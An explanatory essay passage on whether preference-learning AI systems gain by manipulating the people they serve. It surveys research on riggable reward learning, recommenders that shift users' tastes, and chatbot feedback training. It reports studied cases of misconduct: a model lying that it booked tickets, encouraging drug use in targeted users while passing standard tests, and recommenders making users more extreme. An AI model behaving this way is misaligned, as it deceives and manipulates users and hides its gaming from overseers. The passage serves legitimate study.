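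An AI could avoid the problem by running its tests in secret, but then people couldn't consent to them. Telling people about a test matters less when they will get what they choose. If the canteen offers Ana soup or salad, she has a good reason to pick the one she wants, even if she knows the AI chose the pair to learn about her. She may still think about how her choice will affect later menus, but she would have the same reason to do that on an ordinary day.

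A person who knows that the options may be fake has less reason to choose carefully. Suppose someone picking a computer values the right kind at 10, but knows that the labels are false nine times out of ten. The difference between the two labels is then worth only 1 to her. Under the noisy-choice model with β at 1, she picks the kind she prefers 73% of the time instead of almost always.

### Choices within limits

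Experiments, questions and simulations all depend on real people making choices or giving answers that the AI doesn't control. But the AI can still tightly restrict their options, as with the prisoner and his two library books. So an AI that wanted only to learn how people rank a known set of options would have a reason to vary which ones they can choose from, but not to leave the available options alone.

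Open-ended choices can reveal preferences for things the AI hadn't thought of. Amin and Singh's learner starts with a complete list of outcomes and can only find out how the person values those. If Ana can bring her own lunch or eat somewhere else, she may show the AI that she wants something that wasn't on its list. An AI whose list may be incomplete therefore has a reason to leave people some choices that it hasn't designed. It could get some of this information by asking for suggestions, but Ana might not think of a dish until she saw it somewhere else.

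## Would the AI do better to change what people want?

An AI that has to satisfy someone's preferences can learn what they are, or it can change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. If its designers score it by the preferences it ends up attributing to the person, it may score higher by attributing preferences that are easy to satisfy than by identifying the real ones. The AI might then do better to avoid the evidence from the person's free choices.

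### A child who asks one parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child settles the question by asking one parent, whose answer is final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will score 10 if the parent says "banker" and 1 if the parent says "doctor". Whether the child can raise the score by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would say.

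Suppose the child knows that the parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to favour either career. Asking either parent gives an average score of 5.5 and leads to the same career. The right answer already exists, so the child can only discover it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this *uninfluenceable*. Formally, some rule gives the right goal in each possible world, and the learner's actions affect only what it knows about which world it is in:

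P(goal | what the learner has seen) = the sum, over all possible worlds, of P(goal | world) × P(world | what the learner has seen)

Now suppose the parents' answers are independent, so all four pairs of answers are equally likely. The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent and still expects 5.5. This process is *unriggable*, because the learner cannot change what it will learn on average. But the child can still influence it. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides the career, so no fact about that world could make one career right.

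Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can get 10 by asking the mother or 1 by asking the father. Although the child seems to be asking for advice, choosing which parent to ask determines the answer. This process is *riggable*, because the learner can shift the average result.

A riggable learner may even give up points to get the answer it prefers. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career she names, the child still asks her, because 9 is better than 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues proved that any riggable process can produce this kind of waste if someone relabels its goals in the right way, and that no unriggable process can.

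They also trained a simulated robot on a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1. If the robot asked neither parent, it gave the two careers equal weight. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the robot learned to ask neither and take the money. It valued this at 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the step. Asking the nearer parent and then fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.7. If the robot's choice is scored by the answer it avoided, "doctor", taking the money was worth −0.1.

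An AI with a fixed goal never expects evidence to make its decisions worse, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The robot, however, expected to score lower after hearing the answer. If an AI in its position suspected that Ana wanted something difficult, it would have a reason not to let her choose.

### Why a fair average is not enough

Designers can't solve the problem just by stopping the AI from shifting the average. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black. Its goal is for its own side to win, but before the toss it can change the goal to having its opponent win. Either way, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. The AI still reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning, and checking only how often each goal came up wouldn't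 reveal the problem.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to make the goal depend on what would have happened without the AI. They imagine a goal written on a note in an envelope. If someone wrote it an hour ago, the AI can only read it. If the goal is whatever the envelope contains in an hour, the AI can write its own. But if the goal is whatever someone would have written if nobody had switched the AI on, the AI gains nothing by writing a note, because that note has no bearing on what the person would have written.

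They tested this on the grid, treating the mother's answer as correct. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary robot asked the father, who was closer, and valued its plan at 5.2. By the mother's standard, that plan was worth only 2.45, while a robot with the remedy scored 5.0.

The remedy requires designers to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely before the AI starts. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers may therefore have to choose between protecting the process from the AI and being able to correct it themselves.

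### Which Bob should the AI serve?

The child settles on a goal once, but people's preferences keep changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI whose actions can change how a person judges its later actions. In one example, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100.

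If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by turning Bob into a believer, although he would have refused at the start.

The ratings alone don't show that this is wrong. If the AI took Bob to swimming lessons that he dreaded at first and then loved, the same numbers might describe good help. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Designers therefore have to decide which version of Bob should judge the AI. The paper compares eight objectives:

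| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Ignores his earlier objections, so even one exposure pays |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Can lock in his starting views |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob's as he would have become without the AI | Can't help him improve on that course, and may still allow unwanted influence |
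| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how he changes | Often leaves the AI doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob's at the next step only | Makes the AI less capable, and it may still manipulate him for a quick gain |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob, chosen by someone else | Someone has to choose correctly, and the AI may still change him |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of Bob that the AI could bring about | Often leaves the AI doing nothing |

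All eight either permit unwanted influence or can make the AI too cautious to be useful. Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories and pulls him back if he begins to have doubts.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one while he is miserable.

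Shorter planning would protect Bob, because an AI that looked only one or two steps ahead would gain nothing by converting him. But it would encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. Only an AI that plans ahead has a reason to avoid that. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer planning.

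They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which wishes count.

### Making people easier to predict

An AI scored on its predictions instead gains by making people predictable, whether or not they are satisfied. For example, it could predict Ana's lunches better if it made her choose her favourite dish more consistently, which would mean a higher β in the noisy-choice model. Performative prediction describes how such gains can arise by accident, but here the AI would have a reason to seek them.

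Russell says that social media algorithms already change what people want, in a passage from *Human Compatible* quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm may learn to make people more extreme.

The post's author agreed that this must eventually happen in a sophisticated enough system, but doubted it was happening yet. Changing people is hard, and an algorithm might gain much more by finding things they already like. Showing someone a new channel can also make their next clicks more predictable without changing what they want.

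The latest evidence from language models is about approval rather than predictability. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

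Severe cases were rare: the most common kind, which could severely distort a user's beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Training a chatbot on these ratings could therefore reward behaviour that risks distorting beliefs. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me", but any rating they gave before then wouldn't reflect that regret.

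The study didn't test whether training on ratings caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to the chatbot.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The model learned to say that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, and to encourage drug use among users who wanted encouragement.

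In one version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them from their descriptions and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The study shows that training on ratings can overcome a model's earlier safety training, but its users were simulated, so it can't establish how often this would happen with real people.

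A music experiment provides more direct evidence that a recommender can change what people like. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) compared systems that were accurate 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Listeners trusted the more accurate systems more, and a system's recommendations changed their song preferences more when they trusted it. An AI that predicts people's preferences well may therefore also become better at changing those preferences.

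The evidence that an AI would make people more predictable comes from older simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who followed the noisy-choice model, but those with certain tastes chose more reliably than others. A recommender that planned ahead pushed users towards those tastes. Its engagement score was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But judged by users' original tastes, the items they chose scored −0.08 with the recommender that planned ahead and 1.99 with the other. The researchers had built the link between taste and reliability into the simulation, so the result shows that a recommender can find and exploit such a link, not that the link exists in real people.

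An AI may exploit such an opportunity even if nobody designed it to plan ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a news recommender trained only to predict the next click. They trained 20 copies side by side, regularly replacing the least accurate with duplicates of the most accurate. A copy that happened to make its users more predictable was more likely to survive.

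The selected recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection led to larger changes only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between groups of users, so that a copy wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

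### What would people have wanted otherwise?

An AI that has changed someone's preferences may look as if it has served them well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", because the system appears to follow the user's wishes while shaping them for its own ends. Several proposed limits therefore compare how people change with the AI to how they would have changed without it.

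In the 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues estimated this baseline by asking how users' tastes would develop under random recommendations. They then penalised the recommender when users chose things that didn't suit either their original tastes or these baseline tastes. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 but raised the score measured by users' original tastes from −0.08 to 6.21.

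Real designers can't observe people's tastes, so they would have to estimate the baseline from past choices. When the researchers did this, they estimated that the items chosen under the unpenalised recommender were worth 2.05 by users' baseline tastes, when the true figure was −1.09. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but a designer who relied on the figure would have thought the unpenalised recommender benefited users. Random recommendations also influence people, so even a perfect estimate of the baseline wouldn't show what they would want without any recommender.

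In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AIs will influence people and propose limiting how much. They measure the gap between someone's expected preferences with the AI and under a baseline. One limit applies to the gap at any moment, and another to the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose Ana's liking for fish would stay at 50 out of 100 without the AI. Raising it to 60 for five weeks would use as much of the second limit as raising it to 51 for 50 weeks.

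The formula compares averages, so it has a weakness like the one in the chess example. Suppose an AI does something that is equally likely to raise Ana's liking for fish to 100 or lower it to 0. Her expected liking is still 50, so the measured gap is zero, even though the AI is certain to change her tastes drastically.

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. For teaching software, they suggest that the right comparison might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They also acknowledge that an AI can infer preferences only from what people do and say, and that once it has influenced someone, that person's behaviour is no longer direct evidence of the baseline.

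The best way to measure a baseline is probably to withhold the AI from a random group from the beginning. This would show how people change on average without it, but not how Ana would have changed. The comparison would be less reliable if people in the group picked up new tastes from friends who used the AI.

Measuring the baseline later could hide the influence. Luo and colleagues studied the bedtime reminders that kept people watching videos and found that late-night use was still higher eight weeks afterwards. A company that took its baseline then would have counted part of the reminders' effect as people's ordinary behaviour. Luo and colleagues recommend judging such campaigns by their long-term effects on the whole system.

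In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that a baseline can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They suggest also learning people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure wishes they didn't like it, and one of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their preferences are changed, and may welcome a good argument but object to manipulation.

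Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should warn people how a recommendation might change them and ask for their consent. Bob would refuse before seeing his first conspiracy theory but might agree after becoming a believer, so the AI would need a record of what he wanted before it influenced him. Someone who had used the AI since childhood might have no such record. The same problem arises for people whose preferences have adapted to having few options.

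Preferences about preferences may be more stable than ordinary tastes, but they can change too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change these first and then get genuine consent to everything else.

People may also limit how much an AI changes what they want. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to stop their tastes from drifting.

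### A target that the AI can't move

Whether an AI does better to learn Ana's preferences or change them depends on whether her original preferences count or her new ones. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer soup or fish. The canteen's soup is worth 10 to her if she prefers soup, its fish is worth 6 if she prefers fish, and the wrong dish is worth nothing. If the AI lets her choose, her meal is worth 8 on average. If it makes her prefer soup and then serves it, she gets a meal she now values at 10.

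An AI scored on her later preferences would therefore change them, unless doing so lowered its score by more than 2. That reduction will probably shrink as AIs get better at persuasion. An AI scored on what she wanted beforehand would do better to let her choose. Changing her preferences would give it an expected score of only 5, because half the time she would have wanted fish.

So the evidential reason for leaving people free is reliable only if the AI is trying to learn something its own actions can't change. Ana's preferences can still change on their own, and if she stops liking soup as she gets older, the AI has a new fact to discover. But if the AI can make her stop liking soup and then score itself on her new preference, it may have no reason to find out what she wanted before.

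*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that models of people's interactions with AI can't treat human intentions as though nothing caused them. If Ana talks to an AI every day, it may have partly shaped her current preferences. The AI could instead try to learn what she would have wanted without it, but the more it influenced her, the less her choices would reveal about that. At first, its need for evidence would give it a strong reason not to influence her. After years of influence, that reason to leave her free would be weaker.

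The target might also become less relevant to her. Without the AI, she might have had a different job and different friends, and what she would have wanted then might not suit her now. Designers could update the target every year to match her current preferences, but an AI that planned more than a year ahead could gain by changing those preferences before the next update. Carroll and colleagues raise a related problem with retraining. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, asking him again what he wants only confirms that he wants more of them.
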